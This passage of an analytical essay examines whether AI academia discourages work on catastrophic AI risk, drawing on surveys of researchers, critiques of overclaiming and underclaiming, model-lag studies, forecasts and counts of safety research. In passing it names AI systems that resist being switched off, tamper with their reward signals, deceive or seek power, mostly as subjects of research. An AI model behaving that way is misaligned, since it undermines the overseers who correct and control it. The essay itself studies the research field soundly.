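Most of the people the surveys targeted did not reply. Michael and colleagues heard from about 5% of the active authors they wanted to describe. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, or 10%. Grace and colleagues had a response rate of around 14%, if Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is right that they sent about 20,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the number invited.

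Low response matters only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, as in one known case. According to Scientific American, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the AI Impacts questionnaire (the one Grace and colleagues sent) and declined to take part. He thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task.

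If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates concern. Grace and colleagues checked for this sort of bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but a group can respond at the usual rate even if its sceptics are less likely to reply. Suppose non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give extinction-level outcomes a 10% chance. Using the lower figure of 38% for respondents, the share among everyone invited would be about 22%. That is much less dramatic, but still too high for the belief to count as eccentric.

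Another problem with the NLP survey is that respondents guessed the views of all active authors, but Michael and colleagues could compare those guesses only with the answers of the 5% who replied. If 45% of all active authors wanted AGI to be a priority, respondents overestimated their colleagues' interest. The sample was uneven. Residents of the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main society, while residents of Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. More than a third of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter, where they may also have formed their impressions of colleagues' views.

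Field recruited most of the AI safety researchers in his survey from a fellowship he belonged to. They made up only about 9% of the sample, so they can't have produced his main result. Even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, about 75% of the other respondents must have agreed too. The larger worry is that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to open his email.

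O'Donovan and colleagues asked about benefits, responsibilities and everyday harms as well as risks, so their survey should have put off fewer sceptics. But they drew their list from people who had written preprints in four AI categories, including scientists who use AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study the technology. Some of these respondents know AI mainly as users, and may think first of how people use it.

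None of the answers in these four surveys is more recent than January 2025, so opinions may have changed since.

### Which explanation the answers favour

Sincere disbelief in the danger is a poor explanation for why so few researchers study it, because too many of them call a catastrophe plausible or give it a probability that most people would find alarming. Doubt that AGI is near is a better explanation. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and only 27% thought existing approaches could produce it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches unlikely to lead to AGI. Researchers who consider AGI dangerous but distant can choose to work on something else for that reason, without fearing anyone's opinion.

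The surveys also weaken the version of the social explanation based on pluralistic ignorance, because NLP researchers in 2022 knew fairly well how many colleagues shared their views on AGI. A large and visible minority could still impose a penalty. There could also be a penalty for discussing extinction, which fewer researchers considered a real possibility.

Another part of the NLP survey gives some indirect support to the explanation that researchers lack usable methods. When asked whether their field should do more to use insights from subjects such as linguistics and cognitive science, 82% of respondents agreed, though on average they guessed that 53% would. Michael and colleagues wondered why there isn't more of this work if so many people want it, and suggested that perhaps few know how to get results from it. NLP researchers are unlikely to think linguistics disreputable, so even without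 a taboo, researchers can widely approve of a subject but do little work on it. The same may be true of AGI.

Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on reducing risks from AI should have higher priority. This finding is as consistent with a shortage of methods or money as with a penalty for discussing extreme scenarios. Agreeing was also easy, because respondents didn't have to say what should have lower priority in exchange.

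These results concern opinions about AI, not the penalty for discussing extreme scenarios. To measure the penalty, a survey team could ask researchers whether they would think less of a job candidate who worked on extreme scenarios, and what share of their colleagues they think would. If 10% said yes but the average guess were 50%, most of the fear of a penalty would be misplaced, whereas the fear would be justified if both figures were 50%.

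Researchers may not want to admit to such a prejudice, or to having given in to it. Social scientists can use a list experiment to get around this. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with those four statements and a fifth, "I have dropped a project because colleagues would think less of me for it." If the averages were 2.0 and 2.15, that would mean about 15% of researchers had dropped a project for that reason, but nobody would know which ones.

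## Claims checked against outcomes: research papers and forecasts

The surveys show what researchers believe about AI, but not whether they are right. Later tests and events sometimes show whether a claim about what AI systems can do was correct. The field's distrust of grand claims is a useful correction if researchers mostly err by claiming too much, but it may have gone too far if they also often claim too little.

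### Human parity in translation

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's best system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They defined parity narrowly. Bilingual crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) scored each translated sentence from 0 to 100 for how accurately it conveyed the Chinese, and the machine achieved parity if its scores did not differ from the professionals' by a statistically significant amount. They added that the machine still made mistakes and that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects.

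Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. If readers really preferred the human translation in 55% of cases, a test with 100 judgements would fail to detect this preference nearly nine times in ten. A small enough study could therefore find parity between translators of quite different quality.

In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Castilho and colleagues used the same translations to test whether the result depended on the study's design. They asked professional translators which version better conveyed the original. The translators chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4% when they saw isolated sentences, a difference too small to establish a preference. When they saw whole articles, they chose the machine 37.0% of the time and the human 52.0%. Some errors can't be seen in a single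 sentence. In one article, Microsoft's system called a Hong Kong festival the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" and then, a sentence later, the "Python Cultural Festival".

Two other features of the original study had helped the machine. Half of the Chinese texts were translations from English, and translated text is usually simpler and so easier to translate again. The crowd workers may also have missed subtle faults. In a separate comparison, two professional translators put the human version well ahead, while three language-technology researchers saw a smaller gap that was not statistically significant. That comparison had only five raters, and the percentages for sentences and articles each come from about 200 judgements. Still, every change that Läubli and colleagues considered an improvement to the test favoured the human translators.

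Machine translation then caught up a good deal with human translation. The organisers of a competition at WMT (2025), the main conference on machine translation, wrote that general translation had reached "nearly human quality" for widely used languages, although specialised scientific, financial and legal texts were far from solved. This was an expert opinion rather than a measurement. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes tests that used professional annotators and whole documents, as the critics had wanted. The 2018 claim was premature, but anyone who took the rebuttals to mean that machines would stay far behind was wrong within a few years.

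Hassan and colleagues expected a cool reception, writing that the idea of computers matching human quality "triggers negative reactions from the research community". They found this understandable because earlier announcements had been too optimistic. So researchers distrusted even a claim about translating Chinese news articles, which is far more modest than a claim about superintelligence. In this case the distrust helped the field, because critics responded with better tests rather than mockery.

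### How papers exaggerate

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four habits that they thought were spreading among researchers: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what had caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. One of their examples of misused language was a paper that claimed "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. The program had done well on test images that resembled its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to deal with whatever cases patients bring.

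Researchers can also exaggerate by renaming a problem. "Reading comprehension" was once a grand challenge of AI, but Lipton and Steinhardt complained that it had come to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. Researchers can then claim success on a problem they haven't solved. Lipton and Steinhardt made a similar objection to an equation in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that relates intelligence to "optimization power", because it assumes that a single number can measure each of them. This is a fair criticism of writing about extreme scenarios, but it applies equally to writing about conventional topics such as skin cancer.

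Peer review may encourage some of this. An experienced colleague once told Lipton, then a doctoral student, that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take equations as a sign of depth even when they can't easily follow them. If that is common, the same reviewers could distrust bold predictions and reward papers that look more rigorous than they are.

Lipton and Steinhardt did not count how often these habits occur, and said they were only speculating about the causes. They took their examples from their own work and that of established researchers, to avoid singling out students for whom being named "might have consequences". They evidently thought even fair criticism could hurt someone early in their career.

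### Bowman on underclaiming

Samuel Bowman thought the reaction against such exaggeration had itself produced false claims, and he made this case in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, published in May 2022 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading venue for language research. His main example concerns programs that answer questions about a passage of text. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a simple algorithm could alter the passages in ways that fooled the best programs but not people. Their adversarial test had two versions, one harder than the other. The scores below, which Bowman took from published results, measure how closely the programs' answers matched the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect match.

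| Test | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Easier adversarial | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| Harder adversarial | 39 | 64 | 69 |

In two years, programs cut their errors by about half, with the shortfall from a perfect score falling from 61 points to 31 on the harder test and from 50 to 23 on the easier one. Researchers still cited the 2017 failure as a fact about current technology. One award-winning paper from 2020 cited it to support a claim about how "current deep learning systems" behave on unfamiliar material.

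The statement may have been partly true. The 2019 system scored 20 points lower on the harder adversarial test than on the original, so altered passages could still fool it, though less often. The mistake was to present a result about one generation of systems as evidence about the next. Bowman had a milder form of the same problem, because his newest scores came from a system almost three years old, and he said he knew of no later scores.

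To see whether researchers usually studied old systems, he randomly sampled ten papers from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, another language conference. All ten examined pretrained models, which learn from a large body of text before anyone adapts them to a task. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. With only ten papers, he could plausibly have found no newer models even if up to about a quarter of the track's papers studied them. A similar check of a conference held later in 2021 found a median lag of two years.

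Bowman granted that careful analysis takes time and that researchers often need an old model to reproduce an earlier result. But newer models that worked almost the same way as BERT were available, and testing them could have changed the conclusions. On one set of common-sense questions, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a successor, DeBERTa, got 96% right. A reader who compared the latest successes with the latest papers about failures would unknowingly have been comparing different generations of technology.

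In other cases, researchers drew conclusions that the original work didn't support. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman thought the argument was sound under that definition. But it implies nothing about how well such a system translates or answers questions, and later papers cited it as though it did.

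Some tests also understate ability by design. Bowman's slides, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, give the example of a test made up entirely of questions that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero, as would any model that makes the same mistakes. A competent human would also score zero on a test built from their own mistakes. Such a test is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can't measure a model's overall ability.

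### Why it might matter

Bowman gave three reasons, of differing strength, for worrying about underclaiming. One is that a scientific field shouldn't tolerate false claims, because doing so wastes effort on solved problems and loses the trust of funders and journalists. He acknowledged that this applies equally to hype.

Bowman also thought underclaiming could weaken efforts to prevent harm. A researcher who thinks a company's hiring software is biased may be tempted to say it doesn't work. If managers at the company can see that the software does what they want, they will stop listening, even to the accurate complaint about bias. Bowman described how this could happen but gave no case in which it had.

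Bowman's remaining reason was that language systems could cause upheavals in education, medicine and law if they eventually work very well, and people need to begin the technical and political work of preparing well before then. He also described arguments that highly capable AI could be catastrophic, including that systems might seek power as a means to other goals. He called none of these arguments conclusive, but thought they had survived straightforward attempts to refute them. Researchers would need to know how close current systems were to that level of capability if the arguments were right, and correcting them if they were wrong would free money for other work.

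The paper is also evidence about the norm against discussing extreme scenarios. Bowman remarked that the language literature rarely discussed such risks, and when he circulated a draft he said he hoped to introduce the arguments to colleagues, most of whom seemed not to have encountered them. A leading conference accepted the paper, which presented those arguments at length. But Bowman was an established professor and the paper was mainly about how to report results, so a student whose paper was wholly about catastrophe might have been received differently.

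Bowman proposed that authors reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately asked less of authors reporting successes. Developers usually check that a new model can still do what its predecessor could, but they have less reason to recheck what the predecessor failed at. Outdated reports of failure are therefore less likely to be noticed than outdated reports of success, and can circulate for years.

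### An ordinary explanation

When Bowman posted the draft on an online forum for AI alignment researchers, one reader accepted his criticisms of particular papers but doubted that the mistakes were a reaction to hype. Academics in many fields understate what existing methods can do, even in fields without hype. They often need a flaw in an old method to justify a new one. Others copy a description of an earlier result without checking that it still holds.

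Two of Bowman's examples fit this explanation better than his own, because the researchers described a weakness in earlier systems and then presented a method to fix it. Researchers who wanted to dampen expectations of AI would probably not present the fix. Another reader pointed to a research team that reported 91% for its own ethics model and about 52% for GPT-3, a larger model from OpenAI. The abstract didn't mention that GPT-3 reached about 84% when the team gave it better instructions and some examples.

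Bowman replied that an earlier draft had discussed some of these motives, and conceded that his account was a little too charitable to some authors. This doesn't affect his evidence that the claims were misleading, but the motive matters for whether academia penalises discussion of extreme scenarios. A researcher who makes a rival's model look weak so that her own looks strong is both underclaiming and overclaiming, for reasons unrelated to a fear of sounding like a futurist.

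Bowman also chose most of his cases because they illustrated the problem. The cases show that respected researchers made such mistakes, but not how many did or whether overclaiming was more common. He did include an example of hype, Microsoft's claim of human parity.

### Old models in new papers

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) later measured the lag on a much larger scale in *Frontier Lag*. They identified 18,574 papers, published between 2022 and spring 2026, that tested language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding, education and science. They used an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150, to compare the best model in each paper with the best one available when its authors probably ran their tests.

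Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points above its older and cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About one paper in six tested the best model available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have been run. Most papers didn't give a date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with a score, the median was 3.52. Those papers' authors may have been unusually careful in other respects, so the figure for the whole literature could well be higher. The claim that papers typically tested a model somewhat behind the best is still safer than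 the median of 10.45 points.

An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about AI or language models in general. This is the problem Bowman described, on a larger scale. A doctor or civil servant who reads only the abstract will conclude that AI in general failed, even if the body of the paper accurately describes the model tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. If researchers were choosing old models to make AI look bad, the gap would probably be larger in the negative papers. It was 0.29 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so hostility to AI doesn't seem to explain the lag.

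A lag can make the literature too pessimistic even if it affects both kinds of paper equally, because a newer model will usually repeat an older one's successes but may not repeat its failures. How often this happens is unknown. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and a better model might fail many of them too.

The lag can also be measured by the age of the models that studies name. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records of medical research on language models. In early 2023, the newest model named in a study was on average four months old at publication. By mid-2026, it was eighteen months old. Researchers moved to newer models, but too slowly to stop the average age from rising.

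Randomised trials, usually the most trusted medical evidence, lagged further behind. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues concluded that the lag came mainly from the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials.

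That conclusion is doubtful. A trial that began in 2023 with the then-current version of ChatGPT and finished in 2025 would land in the discontinued group because it had taken so long. Looking only at models still in development therefore excludes many of the slow trials and makes trials look faster than they are. That comparison also included only 22 trials. Researchers could design trials that let them replace the model partway through, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest, but the delay itself is probably part of the problem.

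In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) found a shorter lag in a much smaller collection. The newest model in each paper was a median of 281 days old when the paper appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Iacono chose the 40 papers by hand, with help from an AI system, so these figures don't describe research in general. Only three of the 40 papers clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model.

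Iacono more usefully points out that conclusions age at different rates. A claim that AI can't do something may be out of date after one new release, while a finding about why patients distrust automated advice might hold for years. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of a set of software problems, and GPT-5, released about fifteen months later, solved 74.9%, though the test conditions weren't identical. Iacono suggests writing "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" rather than attributing the result to language models in general.

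Most of this research applies AI to other subjects, and many of its authors aren't AI researchers, so it can't show that AI academics penalise extreme claims, or even that they share the literature's outdated picture. But it suggests how a scientist could become too sceptical without any social pressure. If she relies on peer-reviewed papers, as she was trained to, she will tend to learn what AI could do a year or more ago. Her disbelief in rapid progress would be sincere, though someone who used the latest systems every day might reasonably disagree.

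### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Forecasts allow a more direct check once their dates have passed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 persuasion tournament and also surveys a panel of AI experts. In 2026 it reported that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Its example was LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult problems from programming competitions.

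This is good evidence that experts were too cautious about benchmarks, but weaker evidence that they were too cautious about the economy. As with the bar exam, a high score doesn't show that a system can do the job, so an expert could underestimate how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro and still be right about employment.

Forecasts in surveys by AI Impacts, which ran the Grace and colleagues questionnaire, have also shifted towards faster progress. In 2022, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, and in a later round it was 2042. None of these dates has arrived, so it is too early to check the forecasts against outcomes. The changes show either that researchers as a group came to think their earlier answers were too late, or that a different set of researchers replied.

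A forecast date should move later if nothing happens. Suppose someone in 2023 thought such machines had a constant chance of just under 3% a year of arriving, which gives even odds by 2047. If 2024 passed without them, she would still see even odds 24 years ahead, so her date would become 2048 although her opinion hadn't changed. The five-year move from 2047 to 2042 therefore understates how much opinion changed.

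For the same reason, a later date isn't always a failed prediction. Dates for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have at times moved later. A slip of a few months over a year may be ordinary drift, but a slip of three years in one year probably means forecasters have decided they were too optimistic about the speed of progress. Metaculus also has separate questions that define general AI differently, and a date for one can't be compared directly with the AI Impacts date for machines that beat people at everything.

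Some forecasters who took extreme scenarios most seriously expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, described a rapid advance to superhuman AI. When the group graded the scenario's early predictions, it found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In a later assessment, the figure was nearer 75%. A development that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months at 65% of the predicted pace, or 32 months at 75%.

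These errors overstated progress, but by less than some of the field's early promises did. Someone who had dismissed the scenario as science fiction and expected little progress would probably have been further off. The percentage is also a self-assessment by the forecasters, and it covers only the early part of the forecast. The later part depends on AI systems speeding up AI research, so actual progress could fall much further behind the forecast or catch up with it.

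Experts have tended to underestimate how fast AI will improve at measurable tasks, so the evidence supports the claim of over-correction on that question. It doesn't show that the boldest forecasters are generally right, because *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. A sceptic could raise her estimate of progress without accepting anyone's timetable.

These errors seem to reflect sincere disbelief more than fear of a social penalty, since respondents to a confidential survey gain little by pretending to expect slow progress. A penalty could still have had an indirect effect by discouraging research that would have corrected the forecasts sooner.

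### What no outcome has tested

A researcher who has underestimated AI's abilities needn't have underestimated the chance that highly capable AI would lead to catastrophe. Suppose she gave a 20% chance to AI matching people at most intellectual work by 2040, and a 5% chance to a catastrophe if it did, for an overall estimate of 1%. If faster progress persuades her to raise the 20% to 60%, the overall estimate rises to 3%. The 5% stays the same, because scores on programming problems are little evidence of whether people could control such systems or how governments would respond to an emergency.

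The absence of a catastrophe so far is equally uninformative. Someone who saw a 5% chance of one between 2024 and 2100, spread evenly over the period, would have put the chance of getting through the first two years safely at about 99.9%. A complete sceptic would have said 100%. We can't tell from two safe years which of them is right, and if the danger lies mainly in systems that don't exist yet, we might not be able to tell from ten. Only people who predicted a catastrophe within a few years can lose much credibility if none occurs.

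Smaller predictions are easier to check than predictions of extinction. Someone who expects advanced systems to resist being switched off can say in advance which systems will do so, in what kind of test, and how often. A sceptic can commit to a different number. The test would not settle how likely extinction is, but whichever of them was wrong would have to explain the result.

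## Counts of papers, people and money

A penalty for discussing extreme scenarios would matter mostly because it might change what academics study. Several groups have counted the papers, people and money in AI safety. Their totals differ enormously, mainly because they counted different things.

### How much AI research concerns safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, has made the widest count. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 English-language safety articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, and 6,772 with a Chinese author. For AI as a whole, ETO lists 261,681 American articles and 459,932 Chinese ones. Safety was the subject of about 4.5% of the American articles and 1.5% of the Chinese ones. The worldwide figure is roughly 3%, calculated from each country's rounded share of the world total. *Still a drop in the bucket*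 gives the last worldwide share that ETO itself published, which was about 2% for 2018 to 2023, or some 45,000 articles.

The difference between 2% and 3% may not reflect a real rise, because ETO revised its collection of articles between the two editions. Within the latest edition, the number of American AI safety articles grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, while the number of all American AI articles grew by 35%, so safety's share rose by nearly a quarter. In China, safety's share more than doubled. For comparison, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts medical uses of AI at roughly 10% of all AI research.

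These figures depend on a very broad definition. ETO counts research on making AI systems work as intended, with few harmful side effects, once they are in use. This includes work on biased data, explaining a program's decisions and coping with noisy images. Georgetown staff labelled sample articles by hand, and the team trained a program to imitate their judgements, so the totals are estimates.

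The definition normally excludes research agendas, surveys of researchers and work on indirect effects of AI. ETO's example of the last is an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain types of government. Policy research and papers that mainly define questions for later work are also less likely to qualify. A paper on blurry photographs could therefore count as safety research, while a paper on how a society might gradually lose control of its institutions to AI would not. ETO's share is much too large to be a measure of research on extreme scenarios, even though it omits some of that research.

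### What a narrower definition does

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers fewer papers but sorts them into finer categories. It used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts. The model first separated AI safety papers from those on fairness, on truthfulness and reliability, and on general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects, so readers can see how much the share of safety papers depends on the definition of safety.

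| What counts | Papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 safety subjects | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| The same, without interpretability and adversarial robustness | 1,373 | 2.5% |
| Seven subjects closest to extreme scenarios | 141 | 0.25% |
| Strategy and forecasting only | 8 | 0.014% |

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. Both are useful to people who have never thought about catastrophe. The seven subjects in the third row are tests for dangerous capabilities (55 papers), scheming and deception (34), the mathematics of idealised agents (27), methods for containing an untrustworthy system (9), strategy and forecasting (8), models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave (5), and biological risk (3). Together they account for 141 of the 55,794 papers, or 0.25%,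 while the broader definition counts 2,328, or 4.2%. Both definitions are defensible, and the choice between them changes the result more than sixteenfold.

The choice of seven subjects is debatable. Including scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may know more than their supervisors, would add 164 papers and raise the share to 0.55%. Sorting papers by subject also doesn't identify researchers' motives. A researcher who studies interpretability because she fears extinction could write much the same abstract as one who wants to debug a product. The compilers wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but they found language models poor at this and thought that even human judges could disagree.

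### Safety research without existential risk

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that people have come to identify AI safety too closely with existential risk. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and sorted the 383 papers that passed screening by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward signals or resist correction. The few papers that discussed existential risk directly were in the smallest group.

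This shows that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence of what share does, because of how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. A paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the standard statistical term for methods that cope with noise and outliers. The search also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the writing on existential risk appears, as they acknowledge. If peer reviewers had been rejecting such work for years, a survey of peer-reviewed papers would find very little of it. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, so it missed most of the research that followed ChatGPT's release.

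Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also argue that the existential framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions. A literature review can't test this, since people who stayed away leave no papers. But at least one researcher has reacted in the way they describe. Thomas Dietterich declined to answer the AI Impacts survey because of what he saw as its "AI-doomer" perspective.

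Keyword searches may undercount AI safety papers if the penalty leads researchers to avoid certain terms. A researcher who worries about extinction might call her work "robustness" to get it past sceptical reviewers, while a colleague who finds that worry embarrassing might avoid the word "safety" so that nobody thinks he shares it.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how separate AI safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who work on present harms such as bias and unfairness. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the selected papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They report that 83.1% of co-authoring collaborations stayed within one group.

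Roytburg and Miller's headline figure of 83.1% seems to describe only the half of the field that had already specialised in safety or ethics. They classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because those authors matched both safety and ethics keywords. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own group. These two figures combine to give exactly 83.1% if collaborations involving mixed authors are excluded.

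Those specialists collaborated within their own camp more often than they would have by chance, since choosing partners at random would have kept only about 51% of collaborations within a camp. But researchers usually work with people who share their subject, and specialists in robotics and translation might be just as separate from each other without any ill feeling. Roytburg and Miller did not compare the two camps with other pairs of fields.

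Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people connect safety and ethics researchers is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the structure of the network, in which a few people have written with very many others. They also write of a "high social and professional cost" to crossing the divide, but they measured only collaboration.

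### Suppressed, or done elsewhere

Work that universities discouraged might have continued elsewhere. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) said its authors knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. But it also mentioned a large amount of thinking on the subject, much of it informal, non-technical or not openly described as being about existential risk.

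One headcount suggests that a large majority of people working on AI safety in 2025 were outside universities. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full-time that year, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Sorting its list of technical organisations by type gives roughly 130 people in university groups, 90 at frontier labs and Meta, and 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute. Most of the others worked for non-profits and small companies.

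The list is rough, and it includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. A reader who does technical safety research at a university raised the more serious objection that the list counts people at AI safety organisations and misses academics who do the same work without the label. The compiler agreed. In an earlier discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he had already suspected that academic safety research was growing faster than the new organisations.

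Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose conference papers matched only safety keywords, about sixteen times the 600 full-time technical researchers in the headcount. Most had written only one paper, but the 1,233 with two or more are still about twice the headcount. Depending on which figure they cite, people can argue that hardly anyone works on AI safety or that academia has embraced it.

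Universities also appear to produce much of the published work. Eight of the ten organisations with the most safety articles in ETO's list are universities or public research institutes, with Carnegie Mellon first at 646. In the conference count, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together these make up at most 10% of the total, and less if any paper involved more than one of the labs. The labs also do research that they publish on their own websites or not at all, so their share of the work is probably larger than their share of the papers.

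Research on high-stakes risks from deployed systems is scarce at AI companies as well as at universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers from AI companies and leading universities and found that these risks were the subject of only 4% of the corporate papers and 6% of the academic ones. Companies were also paying less attention than before to problems that arise once systems are in use, such as bias.

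Philanthropic funding has grown quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord put worldwide spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. In 2025 a single non-profit, FAR.AI, secured commitments of more than $30 million, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin also reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund was planning to give $20–40 million and Macroscopic Ventures $100 million in 2026.

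Adding these funding figures together would give an unreliable total. Some are for planned spending, money that funders pass to one another could be counted twice, and the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), doesn't publish all its grants. It gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and *AI safety funder bulletin* could not establish how much of the unpublished grant money went to AI safety.

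Public money is even harder to trace, because a government grant for reliable medical software may count as safety research under ETO's definition but not a philanthropist's. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy jointly offered about $20 million for research on safe learning systems, less than FAR.AI's commitments two years later. Governments have also hired people directly. In the 2025 headcount, the British institute has about 25 people working on governance, in addition to its technical staff, and the European AI Office has about 50.

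Researchers can leave universities for reasons other than being penalised for discussing extreme scenarios. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. If 70 out of 100 doctoral students interested in extreme scenarios went to companies, that would therefore be normal for the field. Only a clearly higher rate would suggest that derision had driven some of them out, and the headcounts don't include this comparison.

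### After ChatGPT

In the conference count, safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, 1.0% in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023. The share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, to 4.2%, and reached 8.3% at the two conferences held so far in 2026. Any penalty academics once attached to AI safety no longer keeps the subject out of the best venues.

The timing of the growth can't show what caused it. Authors submitted the 2024 papers between autumn 2023 and spring 2024. By then ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations, researchers everywhere could experiment on language models, leading scientists had publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and funders were spending more. These changes all happened within about a year and a half, and each of the four explanations predicts growth after one of them.

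Most of the growth in safety papers came without support from organisations or funders devoted to AI safety. Such groups had supported five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could obtain. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of these connections, which would raise the share only slightly. Specialised grants may have helped to start the field, but most of the recent papers evidently didn't need them.

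A shortage of computing power does not explain well why some categories have so few papers. Interpretability has 657, although it requires access to a model and often a good deal of computing power. Strategy and forecasting, which requires neither, has eight, and the mathematics of idealised agents, which also needs little computing power, has 27. These last two subjects are also the hardest to test by experiment, so their low counts are consistent with a lack of accepted methods, disbelief in extreme scenarios or a penalty for discussing them.

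The availability of methods best explains the pattern of growth. Tests for dangerous capabilities and studies of deception by AI systems were almost absent until there were models to run them on. A reviewer who doubts that machines will ever threaten humanity can still check whether a given model lied in an experiment. However, a researcher who feared ridicule would also choose such a project over an essay on where deceptive machines might lead, so the effects of available methods and fear of ridicule are hard to separate.

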